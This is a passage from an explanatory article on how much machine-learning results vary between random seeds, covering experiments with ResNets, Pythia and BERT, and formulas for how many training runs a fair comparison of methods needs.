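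Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models from all ten seeds on invented facts about people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. Here too, the seed changed both the starting weights and the data. The larger models also include the two outlier runs, which may have widened their range.

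### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan gives the best argument that differences between runs mostly don't matter. He trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images in half. The networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

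The lucky networks had mostly been lucky with particular images. If a network gets image $i$ wrong in a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs, and its errors on different images are independent, the variance of its accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan estimated that with unlimited test images, the standard deviation between runs would be only about 0.03 points. The seed also changed the starting weights, so their individual values cannot have had much effect on true accuracy with this recipe.

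Individual predictions still varied a great deal between runs. For example, 36% of the networks classified one test image correctly. Two networks like these tend to disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong, which would be about 560 of the 10,000 here.

Average scores can also hide differences in rare behaviour. If one model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 requests and another to 10 in 10,000, the second does so ten times as often, but their average scores may differ by less than 0.1 points.

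The argument is weaker still for unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a true deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six seeds of a speech recogniser had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings but spanned 8.57 points on a different collection. All six began from the same weights, so data order and dropout were enough to cause the spread. Stable average accuracy on familiar data is therefore good evidence that the average is reproducible, but not that the models are interchangeable.

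### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose we compare two methods using $n$ runs of each, with a new start and data order every time. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\Delta$, when $\Delta$ is about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

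$$n\approx 2\times2.80^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

With a deviation of 0.3 points and a difference of 0.2 points, the formula gives 15.7 × 2.25, or 36 runs of each method after rounding up. A difference of 0.1 points would need 142. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning of language models, where the deviation was about 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16 runs of each method and a 2-point gain needs 99.

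How much results vary between seeds depends heavily on the task. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examined 25 BERT models pretrained from different seeds. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 on another. Detecting a 1-point difference on the second task would take nearly 600 runs of each method.

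Giving both methods the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them, if seeds that produce better results for one method tend to do so for the other. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, this pairing cut the residual deviation by about 30%, which would roughly halve the number of runs. That estimate is based on only three seeds.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison with two runs per method, in which the average scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods were exactly equal, it would have taken about 12 runs per method to have an 80% chance of showing that the true difference was below 0.01. With two runs each, the chance was about 3%.

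A small pilot can be used to estimate the deviation, but the estimate will often be too low. Knopov and Shvai simulated pilots of five runs per method, drawn from 1,000 image networks. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs being planned, and the full experiments then succeeded only 60–66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. They suggest using an upper estimate of the deviation, which requires more runs but brings the success rate close to 80%.

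### When only one large run is affordable

Few laboratories can train a large language model 36 times. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion weights seldom repeat training with different seeds. It mostly uses three seeds, for models with up to 3.1 billion weights.

Researchers who can't repeat every experiment can repeat the one that matters most. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the experiments on models with 3 billion weights used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat in full. Repeating one key configuration with two more seeds confirmed the main benefit, but a smaller effect on verbatim recall appeared in only two of the three seeds. Three runs can reveal an unreliable effect like this, but they give only a rough estimate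 of the standard deviation between seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

Another option is to compare seeds in smaller models, as *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) does with three seeds for each of four designs. This is useful, but it may miss problems that appear only in larger models. In PolyPythias, the failed runs occurred only at the largest of the five sizes.

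A laboratory that can train a model only once can still make that run useful to others by publishing the starting weights, the data order and intermediate checkpoints. Another group could then train from the same starting weights with a different data order, or from different weights with the same order, and so add a second cell to a crossed design. Publishing the starting weights is safer than publishing a seed, because the same seed can produce different numbers on other hardware. Outsiders could also use the weights to test for a seed fingerprint.

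A claim based on one training run should be about the model tested, not the recipe that produced it. This is true even if the fine-tuning is repeated. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of their pretrained networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in the results. Averaging unlimited fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 14%.
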